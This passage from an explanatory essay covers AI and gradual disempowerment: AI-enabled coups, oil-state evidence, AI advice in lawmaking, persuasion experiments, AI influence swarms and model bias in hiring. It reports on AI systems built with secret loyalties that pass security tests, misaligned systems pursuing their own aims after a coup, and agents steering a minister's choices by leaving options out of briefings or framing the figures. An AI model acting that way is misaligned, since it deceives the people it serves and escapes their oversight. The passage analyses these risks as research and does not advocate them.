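Still, a leader who has to rely on many people takes a risk with each of them. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a single AI model directs all 20 units and has the same 10% chance of refusing, the coup goes ahead 90% of the time. (Real officers watch each other, so their refusals are not independent either.)

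A developer could also train the model to refuse unlawful orders, and all 20 units would refuse together, which no human army could guarantee. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government predict protests and stop them before they grow, so it would rarely need to give an order that anyone might refuse.

### Laws that people make and apply

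In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries that thought this too harsh often valued the goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were worth. Many jurors would not apply the law Parliament had written, and for decades their view decided who lived. A model as formalist as the one Posner and Saran tested would presumably have recorded the true value.

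Juries have used the same freedom badly. In the American South, all-white juries acquitted white men who had murdered Black people. So how a law is applied depends on the values of the people applying it, which may be better or worse than the values in the statute.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could loosen this tie wherever people now handle the law. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The law could become so complicated that citizens would need an AI system to find out what it required of them, leaving them little chance of challenging the law.

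### A remedy that makes people dependent

If people lose their wages, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues use this remedy to explain how solving an economic problem can create a political one. A government that lives off its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation, but that dependence reverses once citizens rely on the government for a share of the proceeds of AI. For example, people who pay in 10 units of tax might receive 60, and a government that wanted to quiet them could threaten to cut the payment.

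In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, researcher Tom Davidson suggests a way to avoid this. The state could give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new government decision every year.

In the discussion under the critique, Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. Another reply pointed out that someone who loses her savings but can still work does not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. Davidson's scheme would probably help, because seizing everyone's shares is more drastic than failing to raise a benefit. But it would not give people back anything they could withhold from the government.

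### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

The historical case for the argument comes largely from the sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that European rulers built their states to fight wars. Wars required more money and men than rulers could easily seize, so rulers had to bargain with the people who could supply them, and over the centuries they conceded parliaments, legal rights and public services. Charles I of England, for example, ruled without a parliament for 11 years until 1640, when he had to call one to raise money to fight the Scots. Parliament soon began to take away his powers.

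Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, describe the bargain from the taxpayer's side. People who can move their business abroad or hide it will pay taxes more willingly if they trust the ruler to spend the money as agreed. A ruler's promise alone is not very credible, but it becomes credible when institutions let taxpayers punish the ruler for breaking it.

Being needed does not guarantee a voice, though. Russia's tsars needed peasants for taxes and armies, and they secured both by tying the peasants to the land as serfs. In Qatar today, foreigners do most of the work and have almost no say in politics, partly because employers can replace them. People win concessions when they can withhold something that the ruler can't easily take by force or get from someone else.

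This narrows the argument, but it also means the danger could come sooner. AI could weaken people's bargaining position well before it does most of the work, because an employer or a government only needs a credible threat to replace them. Cheap surveillance would make it harder to hide income or organise a strike, even in jobs that only people can do.

### What oil shows

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens, mostly from oil. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live off rents, meaning income from a resource rather than from their people's work. The theory is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, so people demand less in return, and can buy off opponents or pay police to suppress them. A state funded by AI profits might behave similarly.

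*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on natural resources, and many of its calculations suggested that resources helped democracy. Earlier studies had found that countries with more oil were less democratic, but bad government may be the cause of oil dependence rather than the result, since a badly governed country may fail to build any other industry. Haber and Menaldo tried to avoid confusing the two by tracking changes within each country over long periods, in some cases from 1800.

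In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the late 1970s. Much of the long record provides little evidence about oil's effects because few countries produced much of it. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and began to receive the money themselves.

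Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, and about five times as often if "with oil" means at least $500 of oil per person. Region may explain part of this gap, since many of the new democracies were in Latin America and eastern Europe, while many of the big oil producers were in the Middle East.

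Oil seems to have begun to matter politically in the 1970s, once governments received the profits. If the profits from AI go to companies in one or two countries, most other governments will be in the position of the oil producers before nationalisation. They would still depend on their own citizens for revenue, and those citizens might have less to tax.

### Why Norway is only a partial answer

Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. Wiens and colleagues argue that this is because Norway, like Canada, Britain and the United States, already had institutions that could hold its leaders to account. They tested the idea on 166 countries with a model that allows resource income to have different effects in democracies and autocracies. The model estimates how that income changes the odds that a country will be a democracy the following year, where a 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95.

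For an autocracy, raising resource income from 5% to 10% of GDP multiplies the odds of being a democracy by e^(−5.13 × 0.05), or 0.77, so a 5% chance falls to about 3.9%. For a democracy, the coefficient is −5.13 + 4.88 = −0.25, and the same rise multiplies the odds by 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The small effects on autocracies add up if the extra income continues. In the model, a lasting 10% increase in Saudi Arabia's dependence on resources cuts its chance of being a democracy ten years later by more than half.

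This evidence suggests that oil keeps dictators in power but does not overthrow democracies, and later work is mostly consistent with this. Ross (2015), in a review of the research, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports that scholars still disagree about whether a general resource curse exists, although substantial evidence supports the effect on dictatorships. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll), a study of Guyana after its recent oil discoveries, concludes that oil has not fundamentally changed the country's politics.

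This is encouraging for an established democracy, but the comparison covers only mild dependence on resources. Wiens and colleagues put Norway among the countries with low dependence, where resources have averaged 3% to 8% of GDP. The countries in their high-dependence group, at 25% or more, are all autocracies. Norway also taxes its people and needs them to work. Nobody knows what would happen to a democracy that got most of its revenue from machines and had little need for its citizens' labour.

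Kuwait comes somewhat closer. Oil pays for most of the government, foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and citizens pay no income tax. Kuwaitis have elected a parliament since the 1960s, and its members used to question ministers aggressively. In 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Emirs had suspended it twice before, in 1976 and 1986, and it came back both times. A parliament can evidently survive for decades in a state that doesn't need its voters' taxes, but Kuwait's emir can shut it when he likes.

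### Voters who don't work

Governments sometimes look after people whose labour they don't need. Retired people do little paid work, and many receive more from the government than they pay in, yet in Britain they have done well. Since the early 2010s, governments have nearly always raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. From 2016 to 2020, the government froze most benefits for people of working age, even though the economy needed their labour far more. Politicians know that older people are much more likely to vote.

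Votes can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, which counts against any version of the argument that treats elections as a side effect of economic usefulness. However, pensioners live among workers. Pensioners' children pay taxes and serve in the police, and most working-age people hope to draw the same pension one day. Pensioners have never had to defend their votes in a country where almost nobody's labour was needed.

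### An army that always obeys

A state that needs fewer people could slowly lose interest in its citizens, and it could also become easier to seize. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. AI could do the work of the accomplices that coups have always needed.

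They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every security test, sell them to the army and use them later. Or a small group with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to plan, persuade and hack until nobody could stop the group.

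No country yet has an army that could run without soldiers. But the scenario matters because it gets worse as AI systems become better aligned in the narrow sense of doing what their principals want. An engineer would find no fault in a perfectly loyal military system without asking whom it ought to serve, and the same is true of the housing agent that helps a ministry refuse claimants who won't appeal.

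The leader of such a coup would also take a risk. One participant in a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the leader would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him when he could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems had aims of their own, the coup would have made it easier for them to pursue those aims.

### Does gradual disempowerment need misaligned AI?

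Davidson considers such coups more worrying than gradual disempowerment. His critique of the paper argues that the convincing versions of the gradual story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Most people might end up much worse off, but presidents and the heads of AI companies would not. There may be only a few dozen of them, they have strong reasons to stay in control, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it. He guesses that a world where alignment is solved but everybody still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

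He also objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, because people in power are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned systems might govern better. If AI were only slightly misaligned, he expects developers could put millions of AI researchers to work on the problem and fix it before it did the slow damage the paper describes.

Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks people could still lose their influence if it means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without terrible mistakes. His reason is that an institution's agents would serve the institution rather than whoever heads it. The paper argues that society can drift away from human interests while each AI system follows its local instructions.

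Suppose a tax agency tells its agent to increase revenue lawfully, a housing office tells its agent to stay within budget, and the police tell theirs to prevent disorder. The tax agent recommends generous terms for data centres, which pay more tax than anyone else. The housing agent balances its budget by selling them land and moving the tenants elsewhere. When the tenants plan a protest, the police agent detects it early and refuses a permit. All three agents have done what they were told, and the tenants have lost their homes and the chance to protest publicly.

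Davidson asked why the people in charge would not simply change the agents' goals. Kulveit compared their position to that of the British monarch. Customs officers still collect money in the king's name, but the king has no real say in how the government spends it. Another participant objected that kings did not lose that power gradually and quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament drove out James II. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that went with it, but it is poor evidence that rulers give up power without noticing.

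Another co-author suggested that leaders might notice the bargain and accept it anyway, enjoying a century of wealth and power and leaving AI in charge afterwards. He also doubted that solving alignment would be enough, because competitors might choose an unsafe system if it performed better than a safe one.

Davidson has the better case about what would happen to leaders. The paper's argument requires a small group of very powerful people to ignore a threat to themselves for years, and it doesn't explain in much detail why they would. But Davidson's view of what would happen to everyone else is much closer to the paper's than their disagreement suggests. He accepts that a state has less reason to serve citizens whose labour has no economic value, and that an elite could end up with nearly all the power without plotting to get it, just by letting markets and competition run. He calls this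 concentration of power and the paper calls it disempowerment, but the effect on ordinary people, such as the tenants who lose their homes, is the same.

This can happen lawfully. A government that gradually spends less on schools because it no longer needs educated workers breaks no law, so soldiers, judges and officials who want to resist can't point to a broken law as they could in a coup. Voters are the only people with an obvious way to stop it.

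Misalignment does more harm when nobody needs people, so the argument's reliance on misaligned AI is not much of a reason to set it aside either. One commenter observed that even fairly serious misalignment might be survivable if the economy could not run without human workers. Being needed gives people little protection in the short run. The Khmer Rouge depended almost entirely on Cambodians' labour and still caused the deaths of about a fifth of them in under four years. But a regime that destroys its own workforce also weakens itself, and a Vietnamese invasion brought down the Khmer Rouge in 1979. A state that ran on machines could treat its people as badly without becoming weaker.

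## How could AI agents change elections, lawmaking and public argument?

Voters can stop a government from neglecting them only if they and their representatives can still work out what is happening and what to do about it. Politicians have begun to ask language models for advice and for drafts of laws, and many voters ask the same models about politics. A model's decision criteria could therefore affect what a country decides even if officials count every vote honestly. People can also use models to mislead voters, but that is a separate problem that would remain even if the models had no slant of their own.

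### Advice to politicians

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often asked AI chatbots for a second opinion, including on whether his government should do the opposite of what it planned. Earlier that year, New Scientist obtained records showing that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT why small firms were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

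In September 2025, Koki Okumura announced that an AI would lead Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party. Okumura, a doctoral student, had won the contest to succeed the party's founder, who quit after poor election results. Lau and Asada describe the planned leader as a chatbot penguin in *AI have a dream?*. Reports differ on how much power it would have. According to Ukrainian News' *Japanese party plans to appoint AI in form of penguin*, it would make all key decisions, and Okumura would hold the title because the law requires a human representative. TRT World reports that it would not dictate members' political activities but would decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources. Okumura had not yet decided when or how the party would introduce it.

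Even the smaller role of choosing which candidates get money could matter. Jamaica Observer's *Japan political party to install AI leader* (2025) explains that the party has no policy platform and lets its members set their own agendas. In a party like that, allocating money may be the most important thing a leader does.

A politician who uses an AI agent only for advice still makes the final decision, but the agent can influence it by choosing what to include in its briefings. Suppose a housing minister would rather repair empty flats than build new ones, and would rather build than subsidise rents. If the agent's briefing leaves out repairs, she will freely choose to build, though she would have chosen repairs from a full list. The agent could also include repairs but use accurate figures to make them look more expensive, by comparing their cost over thirty years with the cost of building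 in the first year alone.

The order of votes can also affect the result. When the housing office's three groups had to choose among the hardship fund, faster decisions and the treasury, each option lost to one of the others. An agent that sets the order of votes for a committee with these views can make any of the three options win.

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fund beats speed | Treasury beats fund | Treasury |
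| Speed beats treasury | Fund beats speed | Fund |
| Treasury beats fund | Speed beats treasury | Speed |

Whoever sets the agenda can influence a group's decision even when everyone votes honestly and the majority wins each vote. *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) describes how Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried this on their own flying club. They designed the agenda for a meeting about which aircraft to buy, and the club chose the fleet the two men had in mind.

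Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's political slant can influence the decisions of people who consult it. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues asked about 300 Americans to complete political tasks, including dividing a city budget as if they were mayor. Participants could consult a model that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. They moved towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. However, the participants were not politicians, and a real mayor would also have to argue over the budget with a treasurer and a council.

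Human advisers leave things out too, but a minister usually knows who her advisers are and can consult their rivals. That helps less if the rivals use similar models, and the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had similar political preferences. The government and the opposition could then both miss the same option. But an opposition member with two staff can now ask for ten more options in a minute, and Kristersson's habit of asking about the opposite course is a sensible precaution.

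### Who writes the law?

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked it for a law to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters, and he told his colleagues where the text came from only after it had passed. The draft included a rule he hadn't asked for, which gave the city 30 days to replace a stolen meter or waive the owner's water bill. The rule may well be a good one, but it came from ChatGPT, and the other councillors presumably thought a colleague had come up with it when they voted for it.

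The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government operations to AI agents and wants AI to take part routinely in lawmaking. On 14 April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to lead the use of AI in drafting and updating laws (Al Ahdal, 2025, *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight*). The AI system will link federal and local laws with court rulings and recommend reforms, and the government expects it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70% (Middle East AI News, *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*). The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a government white paper in which the system would also measure each law's effects against defined metrics and draft laws for people to review.

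Searching for contradictions between thousands of laws is a good job for a machine, because a lawyer can check each one it finds. Measuring whether a law works is harder to separate from politics. If the metric for a tenancy law is the number of new leases, the law could look like a success while tenants lost their security. The system would then recommend amendments, draft them and monitor the results, so the same omission could survive every stage. Speed has a cost here too, since some of the time that lawmaking takes is time in which people find out about a bill and object to it. (The UAE is an unusual test case, because its national assembly is only half elected and mainly advises.)

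Reviewing a draft may also protect people less than it seems. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers in a later survey leaned towards that side. An official who edits an agent's draft for a week might come to share its assumptions without noticing.

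Outsiders already write many laws. A 2019 investigation by USA Today and other news organisations found that, over eight years, American state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied largely from model bills written by industry groups and campaigners. More than 2,100 became law. A legislator with few staff could use an agent instead of relying on these model bills. But while a journalist can trace a lobbyist's clause to someone who benefits from it, there may be no such person behind a clause like the 30-day deadline.

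### How persuasive are the models?

Voters could in principle reject politicians who rely on bad advice, but models can change voters' minds too, at least in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models, which were instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with people who had no such conversation, their agreement moved by an average of 9.4 points. For GPT-4o, the model the team followed up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

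Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point of persuasion. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6, but the facts were often wrong. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. For open models, this added 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

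The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, since one model became no more persuasive when the team told it to use made-up information. A campaign that scores its agent on how many minds it changes would be in a similar position to the housing office that scored its agent on how many files it closed. The campaign could end up spreading false claims that it never wanted and that don't help it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four studies with 6,923 participants. Each participant was matched with a human or an AI without being told which. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated to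 politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them reduced the gap but didn't close it. When the AI had to write about 50 words at a time and take a minute and a half over each reply, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The advantage seems to come mostly from how much a model can write, so it might be smaller in a spoken conversation. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

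In the last study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

### From a conversation to a vote

These effects are large by the standards of political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on visits, calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate was that these had zero effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in a general election. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't guide voters. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested political advertisements in 59 experiments and found that an advertisement changed people's vote by less than one percentage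 point on average.

Part of the difference lies in what the studies measured, since it's easier to change someone's view of a policy they have rarely thought about than their choice of president. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates shortly before the 2024 American presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

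The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation. The participants had also volunteered for paid research and talked for a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long.

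Getting people to talk is probably the harder part. Suppose a campaign in a constituency of 50,000 voters persuades 1,000 of them to have a long conversation with its agent a few months before the election. If each point of lasting agreement won one vote in a hundred, a generous assumption, the campaign would gain 19 votes.

### When nobody asked the model to persuade

A popular assistant already has an audience. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed British adults for *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2026) and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In the same constituency, 13% would be 6,500 people. If a slight slant in the assistant's answers changed one in a hundred of their votes, it would move 65 votes, more than three times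 as many as the campaign.

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models which side to take, so the results show what people could do with a model. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues tested the influence of models that had not been told to favour a candidate. After 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, the Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

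Those models are old now, and a shift in votes doesn't by itself prove a slant, because accurate answers will sometimes help one candidate more than the other. Luettgau and colleagues also found that people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the web. But an assistant usually gives a voter one answer instead of ten search results to compare, and millions of other voters may get much the same answer.

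A developer could also slant a model on purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies that built them could influence the contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A voter who noticed the slant would have trouble telling whether the company chose it or it arose by accident in training.

### Groups of agents that pose as the public

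People also form opinions by looking at what others seem to think, and a single operator can now imitate a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), written by 22 researchers and published in *Science* in early 2026, warns about this. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied wording, adapt to how people respond, need little supervision and can operate across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time.

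Suppose a council asks residents whether to sell the land under a housing estate, and 60 write against the sale and 40 in favour. A developer's agent then sends 100 letters in favour, each from a different invented resident with her own reasons, so 140 of the 200 letters, or 70%, now support the sale. The councillors would be right to give weight to 140 independent opinions, but 100 of these letters express the same one. Agents could do the same on social media, where Schroeder and colleagues fear people will adjust their views to a majority that doesn't exist.

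Fraud of this kind is older than language models. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments an American regulator received on internet rules in 2017 were fake. Many repeated the same text, which made them easier to detect. Politicians may not detect messages written by language models. In a field experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to about 7,000 American state legislators, who were almost as likely to answer letters written by GPT-3 as letters written by people.

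The clearest evidence of agents at work comes from September 2026, when American officials and security researchers told the New York Times that Iran, China and two Israeli companies had used Chinese open models to run influence campaigns with very little human involvement, according to The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts and filled them with political posts. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and gained nearly 80,000 followers.

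These campaigns were still fairly crude, according to News' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). One of the companies, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts but got only about 1,000 working, and its co-founder said their comments had not been very successful, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*. The accounts posted both for and against Israel's prime minister. The company says it was testing how people could misuse AI models and doesn't run influence campaigns.

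Having followers doesn't prove influence either. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's operation on the platform, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but says it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (January 2026) called full-scale swarms theoretical.

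A lack of evidence is less reassuring when researchers can't look properly. In 2023 a team found more than 1,000 AI-run accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams on Twitter, mainly because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. One of the researchers writes in Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026) that the team's detection software couldn't tell the accounts from human ones, and that researchers have since lost access to the data needed to find more.

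All of these are cases of people misusing AI, but a group of agents might also drift away from what its operator wants. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that interacting agents can develop shared conventions and biases on their own. In one experiment, published by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in 2025, pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same name for something. Whole populations settled on one name, and they favored some names over others even though agents tested alone had shown no preference for them. Choosing a name is very different from choosing a political party, but testing each agent separately would not have revealed the group's bias.

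### Agents that help people argue and take part

AI models can help a group find out what its members agree on. Tessler and colleagues tested this in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), using several thousand people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote down their view on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafted several possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate a vote and showed the group the statements most likely to win. The members criticised the best draft, and the system revised it.

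Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. Outside judges also rated the AI's statements as clearer and more informative, which suggests that they didn't win support just by being vague. The revised statements gave critics somewhat more weight than their share of the group, so the system didn't simply side with the majority. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, and a professional might have done better. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

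A mediator has the same power over wording as an agent that drafts laws. The groups in this experiment had some protection because members knew what they had written, saw the draft and could object to it. A member of the public who reads only the final statement can't tell what the system left out.

AI can also improve an argument without trying to settle it. Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun control and had a model suggest more considerate wording to one person in each pair. The partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversation more highly, but nobody's view on gun control changed detectably. In a larger trial in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them. AI tools sorted and summarised the results, and more than half of the ideas had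 at least 80% support. The organisers had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much the AI added. Proposals for better roads and more restaurants are also easier to agree on than gun control.

Many people lack the time or knowledge to take part in politics. Responding to a planning consultation means finding the documents, understanding them and writing something an official will take seriously. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that agents could do much of this kind of work for citizens with few resources, including drafting policy proposals, helping to run campaigns and claiming benefits those citizens are entitled to. That could change who takes part in politics, since a tenant who works nights could answer the council's consultation as thoroughly as a retired lawyer.

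No trial has yet tested this. Sharp and colleagues also note that it could go wrong, because the number of agents someone can run matters as well as whether they have one. If each tenant has one free AI agent and the developer who wants their land has a thousand better ones, the tenants may write more letters than ever and still have less influence. An overwhelmed council might then stop reading letters and listen to people it already knows, who are unlikely to include the tenants.

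## What happens to jobs, credit and trade when agents choose and bargain?

Employers, lenders and shops are beginning to let AI models help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to and what to charge. An unwanted criterion in one employer's agent may keep an applicant from getting one job, but if most employers use similar models, she will probably face it again when she applies elsewhere. Agents also affect each other when they trade, so testing a single agent can miss some of the effects on a market.

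### Do models prefer text written by models?

For *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, wrote their own version of each. The same five models were then given a human description and an AI description of the same item and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. The researchers presented each pair in both orders.

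A model might choose AI text simply because it is better written. To check this, the team asked 13 research assistants to make the same choices without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

| Type of text | Human raters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% |

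The human raters also liked GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so better writing may explain part of the models' preference for those. It can't easily explain the result for advertisements, because most people preferred the human version. But only six people rated each type of text, and the models tested are now old.

A model could favour its own writing or AI writing in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to separate the two. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their shared preferences among writers would predict, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Żatuchin also works for the company Rankfor.AI. If models shared a general preference for AI writing, a job applicant wouldn't need to guess which model an employer used, because almost any good model would help her. Someone who wrote her own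 application would be at a disadvantage everywhere.

### From a preference to an interview

Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested models' preference for their own writing on 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Models rewrote the short summary at the top of each CV and left the rest unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing, the larger models chose their own version 83% to 91% of the time. The smallest model showed no such preference.

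Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in which five human-written CVs and five copies with AI summaries competed for four interviews. They describe the AI versions as 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview. Their chart appears to plot percentage-point differences, so the relative advantage may be larger than this wording suggests.

Two simple changes reduced the preference. When the prompt told GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, it chose its own summary about 80% of the time instead of 91%. When two small models voted alongside it, the rate fell to 65%.

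An employer screening applicants with a model would usually let it read the whole CV as well as the cover letter. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine models score the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, this advantage fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, when they saw only the CV, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones.

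About 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones under the least favourable combination of writing models. The evaluators consistently marked down letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop. Because models wrote all the letters, the experiment can't show what happens to people who write their own. Other irrelevant details can also affect screening. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that models often fail to rate equally qualified CVs as equal, and that some favour Black and female candidates for software jobs.

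The preference is therefore probably much weaker in practice than when a model compares two summaries. But even a small preference matters when many people compete for few places. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve, half of the applicants use AI, and using it raises a score by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. If the employer interviews the top half, it interviews 54% of the AI users and 46% of the others. If it interviews only the top 5%, it interviews 6.0% of the AI users and 4.0% of the others, so AI users are about 1.5 times as likely to get an interview. If it interviews only the top 1%, they are about 1.7 times as likely.

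If everyone used equally good AI, this advantage would disappear, but applicants would still need AI to avoid falling behind. Laurito and colleagues call the cost a "gate tax". Employers may also lose, because a carefully tailored letter used to be a sign of effort. Pagan and colleagues report that Galdin and Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com and found that AI writing made the applications much less informative, so employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often.

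### Hiring people who trust the agent

A screening model could also change the kind of people an institution employs. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 CVs to express different attitudes to AI, without changing the qualifications. One version presented the candidate as a practical user of AI, and another stressed checking AI output and leaving decisions to people. GPT-4o preferred the practical user roughly nine times in ten, and six other models mostly agreed, though some much less strongly.

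The cautious candidates were also familiar with AI, so they too might suit employers who reasonably want staff who know how to use it. In a separate comparison, the models usually preferred candidates who mentioned using AI to those who didn't, even for jobs such as chef and fitness trainer. Mao and colleagues add that real differences in qualifications limit these effects.

They then used GPT-4o to simulate company boards. Boards whose members were told to trust AI approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw, compared with 14.9% for boards told to be sceptical. The instructions probably produced much of this gap, so it is weak evidence about real boards. The CV results are more useful. If the housing office let a model shortlist new caseworkers, the office might gradually hire fewer people who would check the agent's decisions, without anyone planning it.

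### Refused by every employer

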